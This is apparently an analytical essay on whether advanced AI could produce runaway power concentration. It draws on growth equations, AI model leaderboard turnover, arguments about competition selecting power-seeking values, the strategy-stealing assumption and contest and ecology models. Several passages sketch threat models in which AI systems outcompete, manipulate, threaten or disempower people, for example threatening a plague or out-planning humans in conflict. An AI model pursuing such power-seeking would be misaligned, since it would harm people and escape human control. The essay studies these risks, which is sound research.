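In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), written for the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson argue that AI systems able to do all AI research could set off a runaway loop of AI improvement without any extra chips. Training a new system takes months and testing ideas uses a lot of computing power, which could hold the loop back. But better algorithms have reduced both the time and the computing power needed in the past, so they think the loop might overcome these obstacles.

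Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure whether the loop is strong enough yet. They start with algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability. For example, better algorithms had cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of about 700 by 2026. They then ask by what percentage the growth rate of efficiency would rise if efficiency were 1 per cent higher and all outside inputs, such as staff and chips, stayed the same. Economists call this percentage an *elasticity*, and it corresponds to b here. Progress speeds up by itself if the elasticity is above 1 and gradually slows if it is below 1.

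In industries from farming to semiconductors, the elasticity has been well below 1, so steady progress has required more and more researchers. In AI research, better algorithms also produce better AI systems, which can help find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues measure ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests. A developer needs algorithms roughly 15 per cent more efficient to gain one point. If past returns to research continue, this feedback loop sustains itself when each extra point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive.

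Engineers at Anthropic said in a company survey that Claude models had made them about four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI tools, so by the engineers' estimate each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent on average. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop was not sustaining itself over this period, but say that their inputs are very uncertain and that the benefit per point is probably growing.

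The threshold also assumes a fixed supply of chips, but the world's total has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. A company with a better model can earn more, buy more chips and train an even better model. This loop could widen a lead even if the research loop alone were too weak to do so, and Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated it.

A loop might also run quickly for a while and then stall. Suppose training a system has two stages that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only the second. However good AI gets, training will still take more than 50 units, so efficiency can at most double until someone improves the first stage. The size of such a spurt depends partly on how far software is from its limits, which is one of the main inputs to Davidson and Houlden's model of a software explosion. AI might also get much better at AI research without getting equally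 better at running factories or negotiating, in which case a research lead would be a narrow kind of power. Even so, in a METR note (2026), two of the economists on Cunningham's team say that they don't find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Imitation and leakage

Knowledge may help people find more knowledge, but the most advanced country generally hasn't pulled steadily ahead of all the others. Yudkowsky's explanation is that knowledge crosses borders. In 2013, when he was writing, China's economy was growing at about 8 per cent a year and Australia's at 3, because China could easily import what richer countries had already worked out.

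Adding a term for copying to the growth equation shows how much a small leak can do. Take the agents that grow at 10 and 8 per cent, and let the slower one also gain 2 per cent of the gap between them each year:

dx/dt = 0.10x
dy/dt = 0.08y + 0.02(x − y)

The last term makes the ratio settle at two to one, where the slower agent gains exactly enough from copying to make up for its lower growth rate. Without that term, the leader would eventually have nearly everything.

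Copying is less effective against a leader whose growth accelerates. If b is 2 and both agents have the same a, a follower that copies a fraction c of the gap per unit of time narrows the ratio only while c is larger than its own growth rate without copying, a·y. That rate rises as the follower grows, so the lead eventually starts to widen again unless copying also speeds up.

Sometimes the weaker side cannot copy the leader's advances at all. Chimpanzees could not copy the genetic changes that made our ancestors more intelligent, so they fell further behind. Yudkowsky expected humans to be in a similar position even if AI systems shared every discovery among themselves, because people cannot install a better algorithm in their brains. Imitation might then keep power spread among many AI systems while humans as a group lost ground to all of them. This barrier applies less to businesses than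 to brains, because people can still copy designs, buy products and use AI tools.

How much leaks to rivals also depends on how the leader gets ahead. The essay *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* points out that self-improvement gives an AI a compounding lead only if it is the fastest route to progress. If a system could improve faster by buying or adopting other people's discoveries, its rivals could buy or adopt those too. Yudkowsky expected self-improvement to be faster, mainly because he thought its returns would be very large, though he gave some weight to the view that AI designs would become similar enough to share improvements.

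### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the b = 2 equation to whole economies. Once AI can do mental and physical work, a country can use its output to build more AI workers, which produce more output. If each country relied only on its own output, the largest would grow fastest and eventually produce more than 99 per cent of world output. Many economists doubt that advanced AI would speed up growth much.

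Trade changes the result because countries that trade with each other grow as one unit. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other three quarters could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States might reach that share if it led in AI, but it would also have to give up some trade. No country can make advanced chips alone, for example, and splitting the supply chain might cut everyone's output to a third. A country with more than half of world output before the split would still have more than half afterwards.

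The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that rivals can copy the leader's technology. OpenAI's announcement of o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, by itself made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also train their models on the answers of a system they pay to use, or take a robot apart to see how it works. Competing American AI companies would want to sell their services abroad, and AI systems might teach workers in German factories to build the next generation of robots. To stay ahead, a government would have to block many sales that its own companies wanted to make.

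However, leaks might slow down as AI takes over the research. A laboratory with few human employees has fewer people who could sell its secrets or join a competitor, and a stolen design may be out of date by the time a rival works out how to use it. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. Even then, other countries would catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology, unless it had already used its lead to claim resources in space.

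A leading coalition could itself split. If 51 out of 100 people with equal shares of the economy joined together to outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join. The members could avoid this problem if they could reliably bind themselves not to split again.

A single company would find it even harder to grow fast enough before its lead ended. Suppose it owned $1 trillion of factories and robots and kept its lead in AI for another nine months. Its capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion, to overtake the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world. Forethought first estimated a doubling time of about a year just after AI matches human abilities, but later decided that faster doubling was more plausible if a burst of software progress came first.

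### Leads between AI models

Publicly known AI models have so far often held the lead only briefly. According to Epoch AI figures reported in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year. After Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. The longest stay after GPT-4's was o1's, at just over three months.

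That is hard to reconcile with a strong runaway effect among developers in these years. But the figures count models rather than companies, so a company that replaces its own leading model adds to the turnover without losing the lead. They also cover only models that Epoch could test, and a developer may be using a better one privately.

Followers have also stayed close. Developers of *open-weight models* publish the trained network for anyone to run. Since January 2026, the best of these models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, according to Epoch AI. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap has widened slightly since October 2025.

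How much power 8 points represent is unclear. If a gain of 16 points really made engineers four times as productive, 8 points would make them twice as productive, a considerable advantage for a developer that kept its best model to itself. Percentages of this index mean little, because like an IQ scale it has no natural zero. This weakens the economist DeLong's argument, in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, that AI is no longer a winner-takes-all market if the top model's edge over the others has really shrunk from 26 per cent to 6. A lead of a few points could matter a great deal if only the leading system can do a job unaided.

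These figures describe developers and their models, not autonomous agents competing for power. GPT-4 lost first place because people at another company raised money, bought chips and trained a better model, not because GPT-4 invested its own resources badly. The figures are therefore some evidence about competition between AI companies, where staff move, ideas spread and investors fund the runners-up. They are much weaker evidence about what b would be for an AI system that controlled its own resources and kept its discoveries secret.

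### A smaller share and an absolute loss

Like the group whose wealth grew by 3 per cent a year, the follower in the example with b = 2 keeps growing as it falls behind. By time 0.4, its share of total power has dropped from 33 to 14 per cent, but it has two thirds more power than when it started.

A weaker agent can still lose in absolute terms, even if nobody takes anything from it by force. Every agent can keep growing in the growth equation, but if a person lives by selling their labour, an AI may do the same work for less than the cost of their food. Competition from the leader then lowers the person's income, and if they own nothing else, they may be unable to support themselves.

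A growing lead can also harm the follower by raising the price of things in fixed supply, such as land. Suppose the leader and the follower spend the same fraction of their power on land, so that each gets land in proportion to its power, and the follower needs a tenth of the land to feed itself. By time 0.4, the follower's share has fallen from a third to a seventh, which is still enough. By time 0.45, its share is about 8 per cent and it can no longer grow enough food, even though its power has kept rising.

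How soon weaker agents lose out to a stronger one depends on whether they want the same things. Human ancestors pulled ahead of chimpanzees over millions of years, and for most of that time chimpanzees could still feed themselves. They lost much of their habitat only when people wanted the forests for farms and timber.

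## Whether competition leaves only power-seeking values

An agent that uses some of its power for anything other than gaining more grows more slowly than one that doesn't. For this reason, plex concludes that competition tends to leave only agents that want power for its own sake, although they may express other preferences in some environments.

Suppose two Minds like those in Banks's novels start with equal power, and each can earn 10 per cent a year on what it has. One reinvests everything. The other spends a tenth of its earnings on parks, concerts and medical care for the humans aboard, so it grows by 9 per cent. If growth is continuous, the ratio of the generous Mind's power to its rival's halves about every 69 years (ln(2) ÷ (0.10 − 0.09)). After 69 years the generous Mind has a third of their combined power, and after 690 years about a thousandth.

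This arithmetic holds only if power earns the same rate of return however much an agent has. With diminishing returns (b = 1/2 in the growth equation), a Mind that is 10 per cent less efficient settles at 81 per cent of its rival's power. The arithmetic also requires that the spending bring back no power, but medical care that keeps a useful crew at work may bring back as much power as it uses.

### Bostrom's uploads

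In Bostrom's economy of uploads, specialised mental modules outcompete minds that do their own thinking. Modules that follow a common standard would earn more because they would work together more easily, and some modules would specialise in translating between standards.

Bostrom accepted that the most efficient bundle of abilities might be roughly a human mind. For example, an arithmetic module might work well only with a language module made to fit it. But human minds developed under the limits of human neurons, and he saw no strong reason to expect the same design to be most efficient once engineers could copy modules at will and connect parts of different brains.

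People today have time for hobbies partly because they don't try very hard to reproduce. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, but few men do. Human children also take years to grow up, which has helped economic output grow faster than population. Values can still spread through large families. Bostrom's example is the Hutterites, a Christian sect that opposes birth control and whose women have nine children on average.

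Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, and their population might double in days. If nobody limited copying, average income would fall until uploads could barely afford to keep running, and those that worked for a living could no longer afford hobbies.

Play might survive if it were useful as a display. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is healthy enough to carry it, and a poem may show that its author is clever. Bostrom doubted that much would survive this way. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, which uploads wouldn't need, and an auditor could inspect an upload's mind directly instead of relying on displays. The displays that survived might also be worthless in themselves, like the ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by destroying their own wealth.

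An upload that owned property would be in a better position than one that lived by its labour. It could invest in efficient, joyless businesses and spend the profits on a life it enjoyed. Bostrom considered this possibility and noted that governments today see no special need to tax investment to protect consumption. He gave three reasons why a free market might still fail to protect eudaemonic agents. Their competitors might rob them, by force or by influencing the law. Their own values might change over time. And if a million people all wanted eudaemonic agents to exist in the distant future, each might leave the others to pay for it.

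Theft and free-riding would remain problems even if eudaemonic agents were excellent investors. Bostrom also claims that a few single-minded competitors in the original population would eventually dominate it, but this assumes that the other agents keep spending while they compete.

### Saving first and spending later

In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman argued that competition need not leave only power-seeking values. He imagined two civilisations starting to colonise an otherwise empty region of the universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading happy and interesting lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman expected them to be almost equally competitive, because the Eudaimonians can also expand at nearly full speed and delay creating happy lives until they have reached the most distant galaxies.

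The generous Mind could do the same. If it reinvests everything for 690 years, it has exactly as much power as its rival throughout, and at the end it has about a thousand times as much as if it had spent steadily. Power is useful for almost any long-term goal, so a patient agent with such a goal will begin by gathering it. Competition therefore gives a pure power-seeker no advantage over such an agent.

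Shulman also estimated how much carrying their goal would slow the Eudaimonians. Each probe would need an AI, maps of the stars and a huge library of technical knowledge. An instruction to create good lives later might increase the storage needed by a billionth, and storage would be a small part of the probe's mass. He suggested that the extra load might slow the probe by a trillionth. Over 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light year behind the Locusts, far less than either side might lose to meteorites or to uneven distances between stars.

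If there were endless resources to claim, even a tiny delay would matter, because the faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones. But the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so the race has an end. Shulman thought the incentive to waste resources on speed would weaken as that end approached. A Eudaimonian colony might burn a star's worth of fuel to reach a thousand more stars, but it would have no reason to do so once every reachable star had an owner.

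The economist Robin Hanson, who had analysed such races earlier, agreed that this could work if the patient side competed as aggressively as everyone else and used a star for its own purposes only once the frontier was too far ahead for that star to help. He added that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

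The saving must also eventually stop, which is a harder condition to meet. If a rival of equal strength can always seize what the patient side holds, that side has to keep arming itself and may never be able to spend anything. One reader raised this problem about Shulman's colonies, which would need to defend themselves with few resources. Shulman replied that interstellar distances are large, and that a colony under threat could at least use its resources quickly. The reply to plex therefore works best where defence is easy or an agreement ends the contest.

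The patient side must also keep its goal while it waits. Suppose 0.1 per cent of the Eudaimonians turn into Locusts each generation and no Locusts turn back. Even if both grow at the same speed, half of the Eudaimonians' descendants will be Locusts after about 693 generations. If only one in a billion turns into a Locust each generation, this takes about 693 million generations.

Shulman expected copying errors to be extremely rare, because computers can compare copies and correct mistakes. Bostrom agreed about copying, but thought that learning, enhancement and new combinations of modules could change an agent's values in ways that no error check would catch. An upload might guard against this by giving agents it trusts, perhaps including a copy of itself, the authority to reverse changes its earlier self would have rejected.

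### Competition favours patience

Christiano (2013) argued in *Why might the future be good?* that some values would do better than others under this kind of competition. He began with two common reasons for optimism: people in the future may bargain with each other for lives they enjoy, or some of them may be altruists who use their influence to make the world better.

Christiano argued that natural selection need not replace altruism with self-interest, because anyone who cares about the future has a reason to survive and acquire resources, whatever they plan to do with them. His first premise, as quoted in *Should we expect the future to be good*, is that when one generation deliberately creates the next, some of its members have a disproportionate influence on the result. He thinks these are the people who care most about the future. Patient investors, for example, save more and end up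 with more wealth. Someone who cares only about their own comfort in this lifetime has no reason to save for the year 3000, so over a long enough period such desires lose influence to desires about what the world will be like.

This supports part of plex's claim, since competition does remove impatient values. But many patient values have nothing good about them. For example, a fanatic can save for a thousand years as easily as an altruist can. *Should we expect the future to be good* questions whether people with good values will have disproportionate influence, and whether they would succeed even with that influence. It concludes that there is no principled way to assign a precise probability to a good future, because so many unknown factors will shape what happens.

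Patience also has to be deliberate, because a value that happens to be spreading today may not last. *On Evolved Values* gives the example of someone whose actions make the colour purple more common. If their other habits reproduce less well than their rivals' habits, purple will stop spreading once those habits have declined far enough. The post also points out that people can ignore this contest and use their resources for what they value now, as long as they accept that tendencies like theirs will make up a shrinking share of future behaviour.

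### The exact version for markets

The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley proved a theorem in 2006 about which traders survive in a market. They assumed that the market is *complete*, meaning people can trade claims on every possible event, such as a contract that pays £1 if it rains in Leeds next Tuesday. They also assumed that everyone keeps their promises and that the total amount of goods stays between fixed limits.

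Each trader has a discount factor, which here applies to consumption. A trader with a discount factor of 0.99 gives consumption one period from now 99 per cent as much weight as consumption today. Traders also have beliefs about how likely events are. In the simplest case, where the true probabilities are the same in every period, each trader has a survival index:

survival index = ln(discount factor) − Σ p ln(p ÷ q)

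Here p is the true probability of an event and q is the probability the trader assigns to it. The sum over all possible events is the *relative entropy* between truth and belief. It is zero if the trader's beliefs are right and grows as they get worse. The traders with the highest index survive, while everyone else's consumption shrinks toward zero.

Suppose the only uncertain event is the toss of a fair coin. Ann has a discount factor of 0.99 and knows the coin is fair, so her index is ln(0.99), or about −0.010. Ben has a discount factor of 0.999, but believes that heads has a probability of 0.6. His patience costs him only about 0.001, and his mistake costs him this much more:

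0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.020

Ben's index is about −0.021. Ann outlasts him, even though he saves more.

The reason is easiest to see if both have *logarithmic utility*, a common model in which doubling one's consumption is worth the same to rich and poor. Ben then saves 99.9 per cent of his wealth each round and bets 60 per cent of those savings on heads and the rest on tails. At fair odds, his savings grow by a fifth after heads and shrink by a fifth after tails. One of each leaves him with 1.2 × 0.8, or 96 per cent, of what he had, a loss of about 2 per cent per toss. Ann loses nothing by betting and spends only 1 per cent, so her wealth relative to Ben's typically doubles about every 61 tosses.

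The theorem covers a wide range of attitudes to risk. A bold trader and a cautious one can have the same index if they are equally patient and equally accurate, and then both survive. It also doesn't matter whether a trader spends its money on concerts or paperclips. The theorem therefore gives an exact form of the reply to plex for traders who consume anything at all, because patience and accuracy help them survive whatever their final goals. The result also applies to foresight, since a trader that predicts events better has an advantage even if it saves slightly less.

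But under the theorem, even a small difference in patience can determine which trader survives. Suppose Ann meets a third trader, Cal, who also knows the coin is fair but has a discount factor of 0.999. Cal's index is about −0.001, so Ann's consumption eventually shrinks toward zero too. An agent that never wants to consume behaves like a trader with a discount factor of 1 and would outlast even Cal. If caring about something makes an agent even a little more eager to spend now, a long enough contest will eliminate it, as plex claims.

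Blume and Easley also showed that the result can fail in incomplete markets. Suppose everyone must save in the same fund, and nobody can bet on how it will perform. Someone who wrongly expects a very high return may save more than people who know the truth. Since this person can't lose money by betting on the mistake, the extra saving may leave them owning most of the fund.

Missing contracts can also protect impatient people. In a complete market, an impatient trader can sell claims on all its future earnings, and eventually everything it earns goes to its creditors. If nobody can buy a claim on a person's wages for the rest of their life, that person can spend everything they earn and still have an income next year.

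Markets for power are far from complete. No insurer can cover a country against conquest, and an AI system may be unable to make credible promises about the distant future. The theorem also assumes no theft, so it doesn't apply when a strong agent can take what a weak one has saved.

### Strategies that people can't copy

In 2019 Christiano named the general form of the reply the *strategy-stealing assumption*. The name comes from a proof about games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have a winning strategy.

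Applied to AI, the assumption is that people can use the same methods as an AI with other goals to gain influence over the long-term future. Suppose people control 99 per cent of the world's resources and such an AI controls the rest. People could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI and each following the AI's plan. By symmetry, each group should expect to end up with as much influence as the AI, so people together should expect to have 99 per cent of the influence. They could also still decide later how to use it.

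Christiano didn't think the assumption was exactly true, and listed many ways it could fail. These are the main ones:

| Problem | Why people may be unable to copy the AI |
|---|---|
| Alignment is hard | Building a powerful AI is a good plan for anyone who wants what the AI will want, but not for anyone else |
| Values change between generations | People may save for heirs who want something different |
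| People are fragile | An AI can threaten to release a plague that wouldn't harm it |
| People are open to persuasion | Their own AI systems must spend effort protecting them from manipulation |
| Bargaining depends on values | The side that minds a war less can demand more |
| Some agents are reckless | Careful people may refuse to use a technology that could destroy everyone |
| People also care about the present | They spend resources that the AI would invest |

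Christiano considered the first of these the most important. The reply to plex assumes that an agent can decide to gather power and still keep its goal. People who can't build an AI that shares their goals can't use their own AIs to carry out this plan, however patient they are.

He was less worried about spending on the present. It might give AI systems a one-time advantage if they care more about the future than people do, but he thought it wouldn't change the basic symmetry. A critic replied that a one-time loss could still mean losing most of the value of the future. If people would have saved much more after thinking it over, they will have given up influence they would later have wanted.

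The same critic saw a conflict between obedience and competitiveness, arguing that an AI that respects its user's mistakes would do worse than one that pursues a goal single-mindedly, and that rivals might exploit those mistakes. Christiano answered that he didn't imagine people telling their AI to start a car company because they had heard that car companies were profitable. They would ask it to acquire influence they could use later, and to make sure they stayed in control of it. This answers the objection about bad business plans but leaves open what the AI should do if its users keep changing their minds about how much control they want.

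### Values that can't be postponed

Creating a billion happy people can wait a thousand years, but keeping today's people alive requires feeding them this week. Putting everyone in cold storage might save money, but most people would object.

How much this costs depends on how the spending grows. Suppose a Mind has 1,000 units of power, earns 10 per cent a year and spends a fixed 10 units a year on the humans aboard. Its power x changes like this:

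dx/dt = 0.10x − 10

The solution is x = 100 + 900e^(0.10t), while a rival that spends nothing has 1,000e^(0.10t). The generous Mind's power falls toward 90 per cent of its rival's but never below that. Supporting these humans permanently is equivalent to giving up 100 units at the start, after which the two grow at almost the same rate.

A smaller Mind that started with 100 units would spend everything it earned and never grow, and one that started with 90 would run out in about 23 years. A weak agent that protects people may therefore fail where a strong one would easily succeed. Even the strong agent succeeds only if the cost stays fixed. If the human population grows as fast as the Mind does, or if people expect their standard of living to keep up with its wealth, the spending becomes a constant share of its income, and its share of power keeps halving as before.

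Looking after a limited number of people takes a fixed amount of resources, which is a very small part of what a large power owns. This weakens plex's claim. But the humans still need the protection of a Mind that is already strong. They also remain vulnerable to threats, so the Mind may have to defend them as well as feed them. If rivals build bigger weapons as they grow, defending the humans will take more resources.

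### Agents that want only to grow

Carlsmith thinks the case for pessimism about competition depends on facts not yet established, including how much being good disadvantages an agent and how well highly intelligent agents would coordinate.

In a 2025 talk, Carlsmith asked whether good values could compete with *locust-like* ones, which aim only at growth and power. He distinguished this question from the problem of races that leave everyone worse off. Two countries in an arms race would both prefer to spend less on weapons, so they have a reason to make a deal. Similarly, someone who wants happy people and an AI that wants paperclips could agree not to burn galaxies for speed, because each wants to use the galaxies afterwards. Locusts have no such reason to agree, and would burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster.

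That is a gap in the strategy-stealing assumption, but Shulman's argument limits its size. The Eudaimonians would also burn a galaxy if the extra speed gained them more than they lost. Locusts therefore have an advantage only when the Eudaimonians would lose more than they gained by burning, and the size of that advantage depends on the physics of space travel. One reader of Carlsmith's talk guessed that doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20 per cent of the future's expected value, and thought people would need serious safeguards if attackers had the advantage in space.

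Carlsmith gave other examples of values that might put an agent at a disadvantage long before anyone reaches another galaxy. An agent that refuses to lie or steal gives up whatever it could have gained by doing so, and it can't postpone its honesty until the competition is over. The most effective strategy might also involve suffering or tyranny, which some agents would mind and others would not. Agents that don't care whether their successors share their values can skip the effort of checking. The size of the disadvantage depends on how much an agent loses through such restraint, and honesty may even be a net advantage if it makes other agents more willing to trade.

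Even if locusts won, Carlsmith doubted that the result would have to be as empty as Bostrom's society of unconscious modules. Locusts would need to build spaceships, solve new problems and understand themselves and their rivals. If any mind capable of that is conscious, locusts couldn't get rid of consciousness to save resources. He was less hopeful about beauty and kindness. A gazelle may be beautiful because it is well adapted, but most missiles suit their purpose without being beautiful, and cooperating with equals doesn't require being nice to the weak. On balance, he thought unlimited competition was likely enough to be terrible that people should try to prevent it, although the amount of control that might require also frightened him.

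He also questioned whether any one kind of agent is the most competitive. Whether a shark beats a gorilla, for example, depends on whether they fight in water or on land. If strategies beat each other in a circle, a population might keep changing without ever settling on pure power-seekers.

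## How weaker agents can survive beside stronger ones

Mice thrive in cities that people built, and Luxembourg has kept its independence beside France. These examples challenge a premise of the case for dominance, that nothing else protects the weak. Economists and ecologists have worked out several ways for a weaker party to survive. Most of them weren't thinking about AI, so we can only infer what their models imply for people living beside superhuman systems.

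### Fighting harder with less

Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, observed that poorer contenders often gain ground on richer ones. His explanation was that they have reason to put more of what they have into the struggle. In his model, two sides each divide their resources between producing and fighting. Everything they produce goes into a common pool, and fighting decides how they share it:

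side 1's share = F₁^m ÷ (F₁^m + F₂^m)

F₁ and F₂ are the resources each side puts into fighting, and m is how decisive fighting is. If one side puts in twice as much as the other, its share is twice as large as the other's when m is 1, and eight times as large when m is 3.

Suppose m is 1, one side has 60 units and the other has 40, and each unit of work produces one unit of goods. If side 1 moves one more unit from work to fighting, its share rises by F₂ ÷ (F₁ + F₂)², but the pool shrinks by one unit, of which it would have kept F₁ ÷ (F₁ + F₂). It should stop when the gain equals the loss:

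F₂ × output = F₁ × (F₁ + F₂)

The same reasoning for side 2 gives F₁ × output = F₂ × (F₁ + F₂). Both equations hold only if F₁ equals F₂ and output equals total fighting. So each side puts 25 of the 100 units into fighting, and they split the remaining 50 equally. The richer side started with 50% more than the poorer one but ends up with the same amount, because it contributes more to production and its opponent takes half of the product. Hirshleifer thought this helped to explain why politics often redistributes income from rich to poor.

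If the resources are 90 and 10, the poorer side can't afford to fight with 25. It fights with all 10 and produces nothing, and the richer side's best reply is to fight with about 21.6. The outcome depends heavily on m:

| Decisiveness (m) | Richer side ends with | Poorer side ends with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.8 | 21.6 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 56.4 | 11.2 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 62.3 | 6.9 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 66.0 | 4.8 | 13.7 |

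When m is 1, the ratio of the richer side's resources to the poorer side's falls from 9 to about 2.2, and the poorer side ends up with more than double what it had. When m is 3, the ratio stays at about 9, and at higher values the richer side pulls further ahead. When the two sides start closer together, making conflict more decisive by raising m mostly adds to the waste. If they start with 60 and 40 and m is 4, each side puts 40 into fighting and ends up with 10.

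Closer economic ties also change the result. *The Paradox of Power* (Heley, 2022), a restatement of Hirshleifer's model, includes a number s that rises as trade makes the two sides' work more complementary. If s rises from 1 to 2 while m stays at 1, sides that start at 60 and 40 end up with about 54 and 46. The poorer side's share is slightly smaller than when s is 1, but the pool is about twice as large.

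All these figures assume that both sides' units of fighting are equally effective. Suppose instead that m is 1 but each unit from the side with 60 counts as four. That side fights with only about 17 units against its opponent's 33 and ends up with twice as much as its opponent. If each of its units counts as a hundred, it fights with fewer than 5 and ends up with about 51, while the other side falls from 40 to 4.5. An AI that planned faster and made fewer mistakes than people would have this kind of advantage, so people could lose badly even if they owned a large part of the world's wealth.

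The formula depends on the *ratio* of the two efforts, which may also matter. Ten units against 20 give the same shares as 100 against 200. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* (Ewerhart, 2021) analyses a model in which the chance of victory depends on the *difference* instead. In the usual formula for such contests, if a lead of 10 units gives odds of about 1.65 to 1, a lead of 100 gives odds of about 148 to 1. When two agents grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays the same but the difference increases, so in this model the weaker one's chances get steadily worse.

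Ewerhart finds that this kind of contest can end in peace, submission, insurgency or war. Peace is possible because a side that spends nothing still has some chance of winning. But in Hirshleifer's version, a side that spends nothing gets nothing if its opponent spends anything, so neither side can safely disarm.

A lawsuit or an election campaign probably has low decisiveness, because the loser usually keeps most of what it had and can try again. A cyberattack that permanently disabled every computer on the other side would be extremely decisive. In Hirshleifer's model, the poorer side also always survives and gets a share of the pool, however small, but an AI that could kill its opponents would have no reason to leave them a share.

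### Living on different things

Weaker agents may avoid conflict with stronger ones if they need different things. In ecology, the *competitive exclusion principle* holds that two species limited by the same resource can't live together indefinitely, because the one that uses it better eventually displaces the other. Species that differ in what, where or when they eat may both survive.

The ecologist Peter Chesson worked out how different they need to be. *Niche overlap* runs from 0, when neither species affects the other, to 1, when each limits the other as much as it limits itself. The *fitness ratio* is how much better one competitor is than the other. Both survive if:

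niche overlap < fitness ratio < 1 ÷ niche overlap

A species with a twofold advantage can therefore coexist with a weaker one only if their overlap is below one half.

Suppose each species would settle at 100 animals if it lived alone, and the stronger has a twofold advantage. If the overlap is 0.4, each stronger animal limits the weaker species' growth 0.8 times (0.4 × 2) as much as one of the weaker species' own members does. When the weaker species is rare, 100 stronger animals therefore limit it as much as 80 of its own members would. This is below the 100 it can sustain, so it grows, and the populations settle at about 95 stronger and 24 weaker animals. If the overlap is 0.6, the 100 stronger animals have the same effect as 120 weaker ones, and the weaker species dies out.

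This test checks whether a species increases when it is rare and its competitor is at its normal numbers. Passing it implies lasting coexistence only if rarity isn't itself a handicap, as *Does deterministic coexistence theory matter in a finite world* (2023) explains. Some animals breed badly when they are scarce because they can't find mates. Similarly, in an economy with a growth exponent b above 1, a small agent grows more slowly for its size than a large one. An agent in such an economy might keep up with its competitors while it is large but fail to recover from a serious setback.

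The resource needs of an AI that ran on sunlight in deep space would overlap very little with people's, while those of an AI that covered farmland with solar panels would overlap a good deal. People could survive beside an AI with a hundredfold advantage only if the overlap were below 1 per cent. General intelligence also makes low overlap a less reliable protection than it is in nature. A koala has no use for most of what a shark needs, but a system that could design new machines might find a use for almost anything, so its overlap with everyone else would grow with its advantage.

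People could try to limit the overlap between the resources they use and those stronger agents use, for example by reserving farmland and fresh water for themselves. This would work only if the stronger agents left those resources alone.

### When the strong fight each other

The odds of survival change again when there are three or more parties. The better fighter usually wins a contest between two, but in a contest between three, the weakest may have the best chance of surviving. Archetti (2011) used a three-way duel to study why natural selection doesn't eliminate weaker types, an old puzzle in genetics.

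Suppose three people with pistols hit their targets 90, 70 and 50 per cent of the time. They all fire at once, each aiming at the better shot of their two opponents, and continue until at most one is left. Nobody aims at the worst shot in the first round, and the other two both die in that round more than three-quarters of the time. The worst shot is the sole survivor about 80 per cent of the time, the best shot about 6 per cent and the middle one about 4 per cent. In the remaining cases nobody survives. The worst shot would win only about 5 per cent of the time against the best shot alone.

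By analogy, people might benefit if powerful AI systems saw each other as the main danger, but only if those systems had to choose between targets. If the best shot could fire at both opponents at once, the worst shot would survive the first round only one time in ten. Similarly, an AI system that could run thousands of copies of itself might be able to act against its rivals and people at the same time. People also depend on the same power stations and networks that rival systems might attack, whereas the worst shot stands out of the line of fire.

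*Rock-scissors-paper and the survival of the weakest* (Frean and Abraham, 2001) studies species that form a loop, in which each beats one and loses to another. It notes that such loops seem fairly rare among land plants but common among sea creatures that stay fixed in one place. *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (Szolnoki, Mobilia and colleagues, 2014) gives two more examples, the mating strategies of side-blotched lizards and competition between microbes.

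In the simplest model of a loop, rock destroys scissors, scissors destroy paper and paper destroys rock. If the three species are equally strong, each settles at a third of the population. If rock becomes half as good at destroying scissors, more scissors survive and destroy more paper, the only species that threatens rock. The balance moves to 40 per cent rock, 40 per cent scissors and 20 per cent paper, so weakening rock increases its share of the population.

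Small populations also fluctuate by chance, and a species that reaches zero can't come back. Berr, Reichenbach and colleagues found in *The Law of the Weakest* that the weakest species then survives while the other two die out. Mansfield's grid simulations in *Stability and evolution in rock-paper-scissors ecologies* (2006) showed that all three species could coexist stably if their offspring settled nearby, but not if they spread over long distances. Software can copy itself across the world in seconds, so competition between AI systems may look more like the unstable case.

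A loop of agents that keep one another in check protects its weakest member only if that member can beat another member. People would belong to such a loop if they could defeat some kind of AI that kept a more dangerous kind in check. If every AI could beat them, they would be outside the loop, and its balance would not protect them.

### Trade and the cost of staying alive

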